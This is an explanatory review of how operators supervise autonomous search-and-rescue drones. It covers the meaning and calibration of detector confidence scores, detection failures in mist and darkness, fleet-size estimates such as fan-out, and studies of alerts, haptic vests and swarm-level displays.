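A figure of 87% beside a drone's icon could be the vision model's *detection score* for the label "mist". It could also describe uncertainty about the environment, such as how thick the mist is further up the valley, or give the probability that flying lower is right, which is what the operator has to judge.

The chance that a drone has identified its surroundings correctly can differ from the chance that it has acted correctly. Suppose a drone descends because it detects mist, and there is an 87% chance that the mist is there. If descending is right in nine misty scenes out of ten (the exceptions have wires or tall trees) and never right without mist, the chance that the drone has acted correctly is 0.87 × 0.9, or about 78%.

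A drone can be right to check a possible person even when the detection is probably false. Suppose that leaving a real person behind is 20 times as bad as making an unnecessary check. If a sighting has probability p of being a person, ignoring it has an expected loss of 20p and checking it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the drone should check whenever p is above 1/21, or about 5%. A sighting with a 40% chance of being a person is therefore clearly worth checking, but an operator who saw only "40%" might cancel the check.

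Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) distinguish uncertainty about an input to a plan from confidence in the final advice. A person told that fog has an uncertain effect on a vehicle's speed knows which input is in doubt but still has to work out whether the doubt matters. A confidence label rates the final advice but doesn't show where a mistake might be.

### Calibration

A detector is *calibrated* when its scores match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of a calibrated detector's detections with a score of 0.8 are correct (*Generalization Under Scrutiny*, 2026). A detector is overconfident if fewer are correct and underconfident if more are.

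Researchers often summarise the mismatch as the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of detections at each score. Suppose a drone's detector gives 200 detections a score of 0.9, and 160 of them (80%) are people, so the operator should read a displayed "90%" as 80%. It gives another 100 a score of 0.6, and 60 of them are people. The gaps are 0.10 and zero, so the error is (200/300) × 0.10, or about 0.07.

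A detector's raw scores may be very different from probabilities. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) trained three detectors on the same aerial photographs of wilderness and chose a cut-off for each by the same rule, which balances false alarms against missed people. The cut-offs were 0.45, 0.65 and 0.99. A score of 0.9 would therefore count as a detection with the first two cut-offs but not with the third. An operator who has learned what 0.9 means on one drone would have to learn it again after a software update that replaced the detector.

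Calibration also depends on what counts as a correct detection. The usual test compares the model's box with the true outline and requires the two to overlap by at least half of their combined area. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) shows that this works badly for people in infrared images from drones, who may be only a few pixels wide. If a box of 4 by 12 pixels is two pixels too far to one side and one too high, the overlap is only 0.30, although the box is plainly on the person and would still lead a searcher on foot to them. Training that treats such detections as errors lowers their confidence scores, so the model becomes underconfident about small figures. Zhang and Su replaced the overlap with a measure based on distance, which improved calibration by that measure without making detection noticeably worse.

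Good calibration isn't enough for a useful display. A detector that is right 75% of the time and shows "75%" beside every detection is perfectly calibrated, but the operator can't use the number to choose which detections to check.

### Mist, dust and darkness

Engineers usually calibrate a detector's confidence on images like those it was trained on. In *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (2021), Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues, from the group behind DroneResponse, warn that a model can give wrong answers with high confidence when flight conditions differ from those in its training images. They give the example of a model trained only on images with good visibility.

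A detector's confidence scores can become less reliable in bad weather. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), which used driving images, the calibration error of Faster R-CNN, a common detector, rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain. Smaller, faster detectors kept more consistent scores. Scores can also be unreliable when a drone flies high and objects look tiny. *Online Planning for Sparse Ground Target Search from a High-Altitude UAV* (2026) notes that some methods for finding tiny objects lose image resolution, which leads to uncalibrated scores and false detections.

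Recalibration, which adjusts the confidence scores after training, can help but isn't always needed. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) describes a detector for spotting drones that was already well calibrated. A standard adjustment raised its calibration error slightly, from 0.051 to 0.058. Recalibration also can't recover detail the camera misses. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a test on foggy street scenes in which recalibration improved the scores, but fog still made the detections less accurate.

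A more basic limitation of confidence displays is that a missed person has no score. Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested three detectors on two sets of aerial search images, to which they added simulated smoke, dust, rain, darkness and other conditions. They kept each detector's confidence cut-off fixed, as it would be during a mission. In clear images the detectors found between 75% and 89% of the people. In the darkest condition, similar to a dim dusk, all three detectors found nobody in either set. Lowering the cut-offs would not have helped, because a measure that covers every possible cut-off was also close to zero.

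The simulated darkness may not match a real evening, but the result was similar on 300 real night images, where one of the detectors found two of the 759 people. The night images showed city scenes, while that detector was trained on rural ones, so darkness may not explain the whole failure.

The results for haze suggest that operators can't judge the detector's performance from how the video looks. In one set of images, one detector found 39% of the people in heavy simulated smoke but only 6% in dust that reduced the contrast by almost the same amount. An operator who had seen the drone find people in smoke could easily expect it to find them in dust.

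In real searches, detectors can raise false alarms and also miss people. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) describes how researchers ran a person detector and an anomaly detector on 18,759 images from the search for a missing hiker, Patricia Wu-Murad. Neither gave a useful lead. The person detector labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people, and it missed members of the search team.

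Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend telling operators which conditions make a detector fail and having the drone recognise those conditions during the flight. Darkness is easy to recognise because a drone can measure the light. A message that the person detector misses almost everyone in this light would be more useful than any score on individual detections. It would also appear when the screen shows no detections. Without it, the operator could not tell whether the detector had missed people or the valley had nobody in it.

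### A test of confidence labels

Tatasciore and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions when they see a program's confidence. They added confidence labels to the vehicle-selection task. Each of 131 students completed 200 missions, 100 with the low-transparency display and 100 with the high-transparency one. The students had 25 seconds per decision, and the program's advice was right 75% of the time. For 67 of them, each recommendation was labeled "somewhat confident" or "highly confident", and the training explained that these meant 60% and 90% confidence. The other 64 saw no label.

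The labels were accurate. In each block of 100 missions, 50 recommendations were labeled "somewhat confident", and 30 of these were right. Another 50 were labeled "highly confident", and 45 of these were right.

| Labels | Transparency | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Sensitivity d′ | Response bias c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Low | 85% | 72% | 1.79 | −0.23 |
| No | High | 91% | 73% | 2.18 | −0.40 |
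| Yes | Low | 87% | 72% | 1.83 | −0.27 |
| Yes | High | 91% | 73% | 2.13 | −0.39 |

The labels made no overall difference to any of these measures, or to decision time, workload, trust or usability. Transparency raised the acceptance of right advice with and without labels. (The paper's summary of overall averages gives 91% for low transparency and 86% for high, but its text and its detailed results agree with the figures here, so the summary appears to swap the two.)

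When the label was "highly confident" rather than "somewhat confident", the students accepted more of the right advice (91% vs. 87%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (64% vs. 74%). They also made correct decisions faster (10.3 vs. 12.0 seconds) and rated their workload lower. They accepted advice more readily (their response bias moved from −0.23 to −0.53), but their ability to tell right advice from wrong (their sensitivity) did not reliably change.

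When advice was labeled "somewhat confident", students rejected wrong advice about as often with the high-transparency display (75%) as with the low-transparency one (74%). The researchers had hoped the label would prompt people to study the fuller display and so find the mistake.

One reason may be that the researchers assigned the labels at random among the right and wrong recommendations, so a label did not indicate what kind of mistake to look for. A drone's confidence score, by contrast, would tend to drop when the picture is poor, which is also when the operator has most trouble judging the video.

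### Why accurate labels helped so little

A student who never checks the map should accept all the advice, because both labels mean that it is more likely right than wrong. This student will be right 75% of the time with or without labels. Only people who check the advice and remain unsure can benefit from the labels.

A calculation that is not in the paper shows how much they could gain. Imagine an ideal judge whose evidence from the map amounts to a single number x. It follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 when the advice is right and on −1 when it is wrong. The distance between the centres is the judge's sensitivity, d′ = 2, which is close to the students' own. If p is the probability that the advice is right before the judge looks at the map, the judge makes the most correct choices by accepting whenever x is above

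t = −ln[p / (1 − p)] / d′

The judge then accepts a share Φ(1 − t) of the right advice and rejects a share Φ(1 + t) of the wrong advice, where Φ(y) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of y.

- Without labels, p = 0.75 and t ≈ −0.55. The judge accepts 93.9% of right advice and rejects 67.4% of wrong advice, so the accuracy is 0.75 × 0.939 + 0.25 × 0.674 ≈ 87.3%.
- With "highly confident", p = 0.90 and t ≈ −1.10. The rates are 98.2% and 46.1%, and the accuracy is 0.90 × 0.982 + 0.10 × 0.461 ≈ 93.0%.
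- With "somewhat confident", p = 0.60 and t ≈ −0.20. The rates are 88.5% and 78.7%, and the accuracy is 0.60 × 0.885 + 0.40 × 0.787 ≈ 84.6%.

Each label appears on half of the missions, so accuracy with labels is the average of 93.0% and 84.6%, or about 88.8%. Perfect use of the labels would therefore gain 1.5 percentage points, or three more correct choices in 200 missions. The students' average rates imply that they were right about 84% of the time without labels and 85% with them. A study of this size could easily miss a difference this small.

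The ideal judge also catches only 46% of the errors labelled "highly confident", while the students catch 64%. Accepting more of these errors is therefore the correct response to the label if both kinds of mistake are equally serious. In a search they aren't, and designers can't expect an accurate confidence label to encourage operators to catch confident errors.

Other label values would help more. In each row below, the advice is still right in 75% of missions overall.

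| What the labels mean | Accuracy without checking | Accuracy of the ideal judge |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 75% | 87.3% |
| 90% and 60%, each on half of the missions | 75% | 88.8% |
| 99% and 51%, each on half of the missions | 75% | 91.6% |
| 89% on 78% of missions, 25% on the rest | 86% | 91.4% |
| 90% on 80% of missions, 15% on the rest | 89% | 92.5% |

Moving the labels further apart helps the judge even if both stay above 50%, because the judge can accept nearly all the advice with the higher label and concentrate on the rest. Once one label falls below 50%, people who don't check can also benefit by choosing the other plan whenever they see that label.

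A designer can't choose these values freely, because they depend on how well the software's confidence scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measure this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the scores are no help, and 1 means they separate the answers perfectly. If ties count as half, the 60% and 90% labels have a value of 0.70.

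Li and Steyvers asked 110 people which colour was most common in a moving field of dots, then showed them a program's answer and its confidence from 0 to 100. People were right about 55% of the time on their own. With a program that was right 66% of the time, their final accuracy rose with the separation:

| Program's accuracy | Separation of right and wrong answers | People's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
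| 66% | 0.50 | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 78% |

The small difference between the first two rows fits the small effect of the labels in the vehicle task. The last row is more surprising, because a less accurate program helped people just as much when its confidence clearly showed which answers were wrong. A search team might do better with a detector that finds slightly fewer people but gives its false sightings low scores. But seeing the right answer after every trial helped the participants learn what the numbers meant, and a drone operator may never find out whether a distant shape was a person.

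### Pilots who gained from changing confidence

A confidence display helped flight instructors in an older experiment with a harder task. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructors each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a program that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of them knew only how reliable the program was overall. The others also saw its current confidence, updated throughout the flight.

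The pilots with updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the program's accuracy more precisely.

Tatasciore and colleagues consider the label values an important difference between the two experiments. McGuirl and Sarter's program was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high but only 25% when it was low. Pilots could do well by rejecting all low-confidence advice, and many reported doing so, although this meant also rejecting the quarter of it that was right. This would be a bad habit for an operator searching for a person, because one in four of the dismissed sightings would be real.

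The experiments also differed in timing. A student made one choice and moved on, whereas a pilot could see the confidence fall while flying and change course. The operator of a descending drone can also respond while the drone is flying. If the mist score falls from 0.87 to 0.50 as the drone gets lower, the operator has a reason to send it back up, but a label fixed at the moment of the decision would not show that fall.

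Competing tasks may also affect whether a confidence display helps. Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments by Wiczorek and Manzey in which participants who were also doing another task made better decisions with alarms that had several levels of likelihood than with alarms that were only on or off. In two experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, participants only had to sort images by the colour of their dots, and a graded estimate of certainty did not help them, whatever its format. People who have little time to check, such as operators with four drones, may rely more on a confidence level.

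Statements about environmental uncertainty helped people reject wrong advice in Mercado and colleagues' experiment, a better result than the 2024 labels produced. Unlike "somewhat confident", such statements give the person something to check. In the mist report, for example, the drone could add that the haze might be sun glare on the lens. However, the studies used different tasks, and nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of message within one drone task.

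### Explaining only doubtful decisions

The revised DroneResponse display opened a detailed explanation only when the drone's confidence in a decision was below a threshold. This demands less of the operator's attention, and it works well if most wrong decisions have low confidence scores.

The threshold can hide errors from the operator. Suppose the drones make 200 reports in a long search, 180 of them above the threshold, and that 95% of the reports above the threshold and half of those below it are right. The operator sees detailed explanations for the 20 reports below the threshold, ten of which are errors. Another nine errors are above the threshold and get no detailed explanation. The operator therefore sees just over half of the errors by reading explanations for a tenth of the reports, which is an efficient use of time. But if the drones enter a kind of haze that the model wasn't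 trained on, and only 80% of the reports above the threshold are right, 36 errors get no detailed explanation and the display looks the same as before.

To catch such errors, DroneResponse uses reliability as well as confidence, and Abraham and colleagues propose two ways to estimate it. One is to run the model several times with different parts switched off at random. If the results vary widely, the model is uncertain. The other is to compare the scene with the training images on features such as weather, light and viewing angle. In their example, a drone in snow detects a possible victim with a score of 0.43, and the training images included few snowy scenes. The drone therefore prompts the operator to confirm the sighting before it starts tracking.

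The proposal would catch some confident errors, because the drone could still ask for help in an unfamiliar scene even when its confidence score was high. It would not catch the drone mistaking a ball for a person on sunlit grass, since nothing about the scene is unusual. The 2021 paper left the full system for later work, so it doesn't show how many errors a reliability estimate would reveal or how often requests for help would interrupt the operator.

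A confidence threshold also doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be, so the operator should see the picture of a reported victim even when the drone is 95% confident. The display could also open the detailed explanation for a small random sample of confident decisions. Each check would take the operator a few seconds, and the sample would let the team estimate how often confident decisions are wrong that day, in that weather.

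### The score or the picture

Operators can read a confidence score at a glance, even with several drones in the air, while a picture of the detected object takes longer to check. But the score comes from the same model that made the detection, so when the model is confidently wrong, the score is usually high. A picture lets the operator check the label independently.

In thick mist, the operator may need a better view to resolve the drone's uncertainty, perhaps from a lower height or another angle. *Active Visual Perception* (2025) notes that descending or returning to an uncertain area may give the drone better evidence, but uses flight time and reduces the area it covers. *Reducing Object Detection Uncertainty from RGB and Thermal Data* (2023) describes a drone that could fly at heights of 5.25 to 16 metres, with a confidence threshold of 85%.

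A closer view doesn't always produce a higher confidence score. *A ROS2 based Human-In-The-Loop Framework for UAV Search and Rescue Operations* (2026) reports a forest test in which the score for a person was 0.72 at one metre and 0.87 at ten metres. In a city scene, the score fell with distance, to 0.76 at seven metres. An operator who saw the score drop as the drone approached through trees might wrongly conclude that the shape wasn't a person.

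Explaining why a system is uncertain may add little to showing that it is uncertain. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which some people read an explanation of an AI system's uncertainty, some read an explanation of its verdict, and others read neither. The groups did not differ in their confidence in their own decisions or in how much they said they relied on the system. All were slightly more confident when the system's stated certainty was high, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The explanations were in words, so the experiment does not show whether a picture would have had more effect.

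A confidence score can help an operator decide which drone to look at next, if it separates errors from correct reports well. The picture is a better basis for accepting or rejecting the drone's report. Showing the picture before the score may also help the operator form an independent judgement to compare with the drone's. People in Li and Steyvers' experiment could make this comparison because they gave their own answer before they saw the program's.

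### Uncertainty about the ground

A drone can correctly detect a person but mark the wrong location on the map. *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations* (Russell Bernal, Petterson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software calculates this location by extending a line from the camera through the detected object until it meets the ground in a stored terrain model. Errors in the drone's position, the camera's angle, the detection box and the terrain data all shift the calculated location.

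Errors in terrain height, camera angle and GPS can make a drone's software place a detected person several metres from their true position. Suppose the drone is 30 metres up, its camera points 45 degrees below the horizontal, and the terrain model puts the ground 5 metres too low. The software then places the person 5 metres too far away. With the camera at 20 degrees below the horizontal, the same terrain error places them about 14 metres too far away (5 / tan 20°). A one-degree error in the camera's angle adds about 1 metre at the steeper view and 4 to 5 metres at the shallower one. GPS error can easily add another 1 to 3 metres. None of these errors affects the detection score, so a display could show "person, 95%" beside a point on the wrong bank of a stream.

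Terrain errors can also make the descent in mist unsafe or ineffective, even when the weather model is right about the mist. The elevation data that Russell Bernal and colleagues use has one value for every 1 to 10 metres of ground, depending on the place, and excludes trees and buildings. Their full model adds woods and buildings from satellite images, but a narrow ridge can still fall between two data points. A drone that descends to a recorded height of 22 metres above the ground may be only a few metres above the treetops. If the terrain model smooths over a gully, the drone flies higher above the ground than intended, and people in the gully appear smaller in the detector's images.

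Russell Bernal and colleagues say the combined effect of these errors is a problem for the remote pilot, who has to judge whether the drone is still flying within safe limits. The pilot would find it hard to combine separate percentages for each source of error during a flight. The software could do some of that work by drawing the area where the person may be instead of a single point. With a shallow camera angle, the area would be long and narrow and point away from the drone, so a ground team would know which direction to widen its search.

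*Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) collects examples of confidence displays for the US Army, including ones for uncertain positions, uncertain sensor readings and the likelihood that the system has identified an object correctly. A drone's display could show the smallest likely clearance above the trees instead of a single altitude. An operator could compare that figure directly with a safety limit. If the display showed only that the terrain data is 80% reliable, the operator would have to work out whether the drone can descend.

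## Simulated supervision of several drones

Suppose the operator in the river valley has ten drones instead of one. Each drone can send explanations and confidence scores, but the operator can look closely at only one drone at a time. If each check takes four seconds, checking five drones takes 20 seconds and checking fifteen takes a minute, during which a drone searching at 6 metres per second travels 360 metres. The operator's information about most of the fleet is therefore always a little out of date, and the delay grows with each additional drone.

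Events also coincide more often in a larger fleet. While the operator is checking whether one drone has found a person, another may descend in mist and a third may lose its GPS signal. Operators tend to cope by leaving the drones alone until something goes wrong, which researchers call *management by exception*. This saves attention, but when a drone raises an alert, the operator first has to work out what it was doing before.

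### Fan-out

The usual estimate of how many vehicles one person can manage is *fan-out*, which Olsen and Wood defined in *Fan-out* (2004):

Fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time is how long a vehicle works usefully before it needs attention, and interaction time is how long the operator then spends on it. If a drone can search alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 120/30, or 4. A variant in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) adds the interaction time to the numerator. This gives 150/30, or 5, because it also counts the drone that the operator is attending to.

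The number of robots one person can supervise depends heavily on the task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood's simulated search robots reached a plateau at about eight, with diminishing returns from adding more. Bahodi and colleagues used Olsen and Wood's model to conclude that a person can reasonably monitor up to three robots. Xu and colleagues calculated a figure of 10.6 for the drones in FleetScape, a mixed-reality interface for building inspection.

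The calculation combines three kinds of event. The pilot had to launch each drone after a recharge about every 526 seconds, which took 5 seconds. Each drone also needed manual control 0.4 times in seven minutes, for about 38 seconds each time, and a new route equally often, for about 51 seconds. On average, each drone needed attention every 263 seconds, for 24.8 seconds each time, and 263 / 24.8 ≈ 10.6.

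This would be the right fleet size if the drones needed attention one at a time, but if their problems arise at random, some have to wait while the operator is busy with others. The table below shows the results of applying a standard queueing formula to the FleetScape averages, assuming that the operator deals with one drone at a time and that the length of each interaction also varies at random.

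| Drones | Share of the time that two or more need the operator | Average wait for attention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 11 seconds |
| 10 | 53% | 39 seconds |
| 15 | 88% | 104 seconds |

A 39-second wait matters little if a drone would only benefit from a better route, but a drone drifting near a wall without GPS may hit the wall before then.

The table leaves out the time that operators need to understand a problem once they turn to it, beyond the 5 seconds that Xu and colleagues allowed for manual control. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) found that including waiting times in a simulation of several drones cut the predicted fleet size by up to 67%. The main source of delay was lost situation awareness. Even in a highly automated system that operators managed by exception, the time spent regaining awareness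 cut the prediction by 36%. A cut of that size would reduce FleetScape's figure of 10.6 to about seven, although the percentage comes from a different simulation. If an explanation helped operators understand a stopped drone faster, it could raise the number of drones they can manage.

### Six pilots and up to fifteen drones

The FleetScape experiment tested what pilots know about their drones as the fleet grows. The pilot wears a headset and sees a three-dimensional miniature of the city, called a sandtable, with models of the drones flying over it. Coloured surfaces mark the parts of buildings that still need inspecting. A flat map and a board that lists every drone's status in words appear beside the sandtable.

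Six experienced pilots each supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones, in varying order. Five held a Singaporean licence, and the sixth had spent eight years using drones for photography and video. In each seven-minute run, they had to keep the drones safe and cover as many of the 532 inspection points on five buildings as they could. Xu and colleagues froze each run three times, once during normal flight, once during a GPS error, and once when a GPS error coincided with drones returning to land. At each freeze, they asked the pilot about the drones and the progress of the inspection.

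| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone status: how many have stopped (perception) | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Drone status: why they stopped (comprehension) | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Drone status: how many will stop soon (projection) | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Drone status overall | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Mission progress overall | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Self-rated awareness (SART, −5 to 13) | 7.67 | 6.10 | 4.83 |
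| Workload (Bedford, 1 to 10) | 4.17 | 5.83 | 6.33 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Pilots' awareness of the drones fell sharply, by 0.23, when the number of drones rose from five to ten. With only six pilots, the standard error of that difference is roughly 0.08, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The change from ten to fifteen drones is much too small to interpret.

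The comprehension score is the most relevant one for judging explanations. When a drone lost its GPS signal and stopped, the display showed a "Low GPS" notice, yet with ten drones the pilots scored only 0.56 when asked why the drones had stopped. A longer notice would not have helped a pilot who had no time to look at it.

However, the scoring may exaggerate the fall. Xu and colleagues divided the number of correct items in an answer by the number of distinct items in the answer and the truth combined. A pilot who knows why two drones stopped scores 1 if only those two have stopped, but 0.5 if four have. With more drones there were more stops to know about, so a pilot who knew just as much could score lower. The lower score still matters for safety, because the pilot who scores 0.5 doesn't know why two of the four drones stopped.

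The projection scores are harder to interpret. The researchers gave a point if a pilot's prediction fitted the pilot's reason for it, so the scores measure whether pilots could reason sensibly about the next minute but not whether their predictions were right.

Pilots' awareness of the mission held up better, partly because their scores for knowing which buildings had drones working on them rose from 0.65 with five drones to 0.80 with fifteen. Xu and colleagues attribute the rise to the live scan of the buildings on the sandtable, but the question may have become easier. With fifteen drones and five buildings, "all of them" would often have been a good answer. Pilots' scores for knowing how many buildings had finished surfaces fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

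The pilots noticed that they were losing track of the drones. Their self-rated awareness fell and their workload rose with each increase in fleet size. Between ten and fifteen drones, self-rated awareness fell almost as much as between five and ten, but the pilots' knowledge of the drones' status barely changed. This second drop may reflect harder work, which also lowers a SART score, more than lost knowledge. In *From One to Many* (2024), people working with a robot swarm also found the task harder when more of the robots were active, but that experiment measured feelings, not awareness.

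Output per drone may have fallen because the larger fleet was running out of buildings to inspect. Fifteen drones covered about 482 of the 532 points, compared with 382 for ten drones. The fall therefore doesn't prove that the pilots were overloaded.

### From planning to handling exceptions

With five drones, the pilots took control more often and changed routes to finish smaller buildings first, but with fifteen they relied on the autopilot and concentrated on keeping the drones safe. One pilot described repeatedly running through a mental checklist of coverage, finished surfaces, sound alerts and batteries. Another set routes before takeoff, expecting trouble if fifteen drones planned their own.

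Most of the professionals thought five drones was a realistic number for actual flights. One said that "five will be comfortable, 10 will be pushing it" and that fifteen was only for a simulator. Others preferred ten as a compromise between speed and effort.

The pilots wanted help before the flight as well as during it. One said they would know where to pay attention if they knew in advance where each drone would go. An operator who knows the plan needs an explanation only when a drone departs from it, so a briefing before take-off could replace many messages during the mission. Two pilots suggested grouping the drones, for instance by building, so that they could supervise a few groups instead of fifteen separate drones.

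Pilots who focus on one drone can easily lose awareness of the rest. When a pilot selected a drone in an earlier version of the interface, the sandtable automatically centred on it, rotated, zoomed in and followed it. This made it quicker to take control, but the pilots lost track of the wider mission, so the designers replaced it with a gentler zoom.

The experiment had no comparison interface, so it can't show whether the sandtable kept awareness higher than an ordinary screen would have. All six pilots were experienced, and the task was a short, routine inspection with reliable automation. The drones stopped for only a few kinds of reasons, all of them genuine. A search also produces false reports, and an operator who has fallen behind on why drones have stopped will have even less time to check whether those reasons are true. Xu and colleagues call their fan-out of 10.6 an upper bound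 and consider five to ten drones more practical. Radio delays and real danger would probably lower the number further.

### Alerts for people watching the map

An alert can save the operator from scanning the whole fleet. Bahodi and colleagues measured how much this helps by comparing supervision with and without warnings. Their analysis covers 21 novices, who each completed four runs of two and a half minutes. A straying robot corrected itself or stopped after six seconds, unless the participant had already sent it back.

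Warnings in the list beside the map cut the average time to correct a straying robot by about two seconds with six robots and about one second with three. In runs with six robots, the median number that stopped completely was two without warnings and zero with them. These results measure how quickly people noticed and corrected a deviation. Nobody asked them why a robot had strayed, and there was no reason for them to identify, because the simulation chose the robots at random.

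More than half of the participants said that when warnings were available, they used the map mainly to send robots back to their routes. One participant reported losing sight of the other robots while attending to a warning, then returning to the list to find that another had gone astray. A list of alerts shows which robot needs help now, but not where the robots are in relation to one another. Several participants suggested putting the warnings on the map, which would save operators from having to choose between the map and the list.

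Self-reports were again more favorable than performance. Two thirds of the participants said that none of the conditions was unmanageable, although robots stopped more often when there were six of them and no warnings. Participants also rated the robots as more capable in the larger group, even though the software was the same. The researchers had kept the total number of deviations constant, so each robot in the larger group strayed half as often. An operator could also come to trust each drone more in a large fleet because they see it go wrong less often.

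### Warnings people can feel

An operator whose eyes are busy might notice a vibration on the skin more easily than a visual warning. The October 2026 study *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* tested a vest with 40 small vibrating motors. Its 18 participants monitored one simulated vehicle at a time, either a car or a drone, while up to three others approached it at 15 metres per second. They used four camera views, the vest, or both. For the drone, vibrations on the back indicated the horizontal direction of a hazard, and vibrations on the chest or abdomen indicated whether it was above or below.

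| Average score | Cameras only | Vest only | Cameras and vest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated awareness, car | 21.28 | 23.69 | 25.45 |
| Self-rated awareness, drone | 15.98 | 21.52 | 21.52 |
| Workload, car | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.81 |
| Workload, drone | 5.44 | 5.53 | 5.79 |

(This study used a longer version of SART than the FleetScape experiment, so the scores aren't comparable.)

People felt more aware with the vest, even when their screens were off, and their workload didn't reliably change. They felt less aware and worked harder when monitoring the drone than the car. The drone's hazards could come from 14 positions at three heights, and the car's from eight positions on the ground, so the difference may reflect the number of positions as well as the type of vehicle.

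All of this evidence is about how aware participants felt. After each trial, participants said how many vehicles had approached, from where and in what order, but the paper doesn't report how often they were right. A beep announced the hazard in every condition, so the vest only added information about its direction.

The result for the vest alone is also weaker than it looks. People monitoring the drone scored an average of 5.54 points higher with the vest alone than with the cameras alone. About 2 of those points came from higher ratings of understanding and about 3.3 from lower ratings of demand. The demand ratings may have been lower only because people had no screens to watch. Averaged over both vehicles, only the cameras and vest together gave significantly higher ratings of understanding than the cameras alone.

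A vibration could signal to the search operator that something was approaching a drone from above, but not whether it was a bird, another drone or a false detection. In pilot tests, the designers found that even simple movement patterns caused confusion when there were several hazards, so they settled on single pulses, which can convey little about the reason for an alert.

### Showing the group instead of its members

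An operator cannot supervise hundreds of drones individually, so designers may show what the group is doing instead. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) compared displays of individual drones with displays of the group, using four groups of 200 simulated drones. Each group searched for the best of several sites, much as bees choose a new nest. Drones that found a site returned to their base and recruited others to it. The group committed to a site once 30% of its drones supported it, and began to move there at 50%. The operator could encourage support for a site, tell a group to abandon one, or order a move once support reached 30%.

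One display showed all 800 drones as moving symbols, coloured by what they were doing. The other replaced each group with an icon divided into four boxes. Each box represented a state, such as exploring or favouring a site, and grew brighter as more drones entered that state. In both displays, the operator could open windows showing exact numbers. In each study, 28 people used one of the displays and answered questions during the task.

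| Average result | Individual drones | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Perception questions answered correctly | 59% | 92% |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 72% | 88% |
| Projection questions answered correctly | 65% | 90% |
| All questions answered correctly | 65% | 90% |
| Best site chosen | 75% | 88% |
| Time per decision | 4.3 minutes | 4.0 minutes |

In simulation, the groups chose the best site about 74% of the time without an operator. People who saw every drone raised that rate by only about one percentage point, while those who saw the groups raised it by about 14 points.

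The questions tested whether people could interpret and predict as well as notice. Participants had to say, for example, which group had majority support for a site and whether that support would fall. The display stayed visible, so they could look up the answers. Their accuracy therefore shows how well they could find and interpret information, which is useful in practice, but not how much they already knew. A freeze test like the one in FleetScape might have produced a smaller difference.

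The groups of participants also came from separate studies at different universities, so the display was not the only difference between them. The icons don't explain all of the group display's advantage, because 16 of the 24 questions relied on information in the number windows, and people with the group display kept more of these open. They also reported higher mental demand. They told groups to abandon the best available site somewhat more often, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

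A follow-up study, *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020), varied the decision-making software as well as the display and found no combination that was best overall. It also describes an experiment in which people predicted how a swarm would move. They predicted its position and shape about as well from an ellipse drawn around the swarm as from a display of every robot, and they preferred the ellipse when little data could get through. In other work the paper reviews, abstract displays did worse than displays of individual robots when people had to guide a swarm to a place or keep it away from one. Someone steering a swarm around an obstacle needs to know about the drone nearest the obstacle, which an abstract display can hide.

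In a *decentralised* swarm, each drone follows local rules and responds to its neighbours. The movement of the whole swarm emerges from these interactions, so there is no single decision for a display to explain. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026), in *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, argue that operators can hardly understand or influence such behaviour in real time, though they can still set limits beforehand or review the result afterwards. For critical missions, they recommend a central planner with a backup in case it fails, and a display that shows the planner's reasons and confidence. They base their argument on a review of other work, not an experiment with operators.

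### What words add

Written messages about individual drones are a poor way to supervise twenty of them, because the operator has to read each message and remember which drone it concerns. An alert can draw attention to the right drone within a second or two. A map also shows relations between drones, which messages about single drones do not contain. If two drones have left their search areas to track the same person, the operator can see the resulting gap in coverage on the map. A group display can keep the amount of information roughly constant as more drones join.

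A map can show that a drone is losing height but not why, and an alert that it has left its route looks the same whether the drone has a fault or is making a sensible detour. Words can give the reason precisely, even a reason that has no location on the map, such as a rule about battery reserves. An icon can stand for a familiar reason like mist, but only if the operator has learned its meaning, and it can't easily express an exception.

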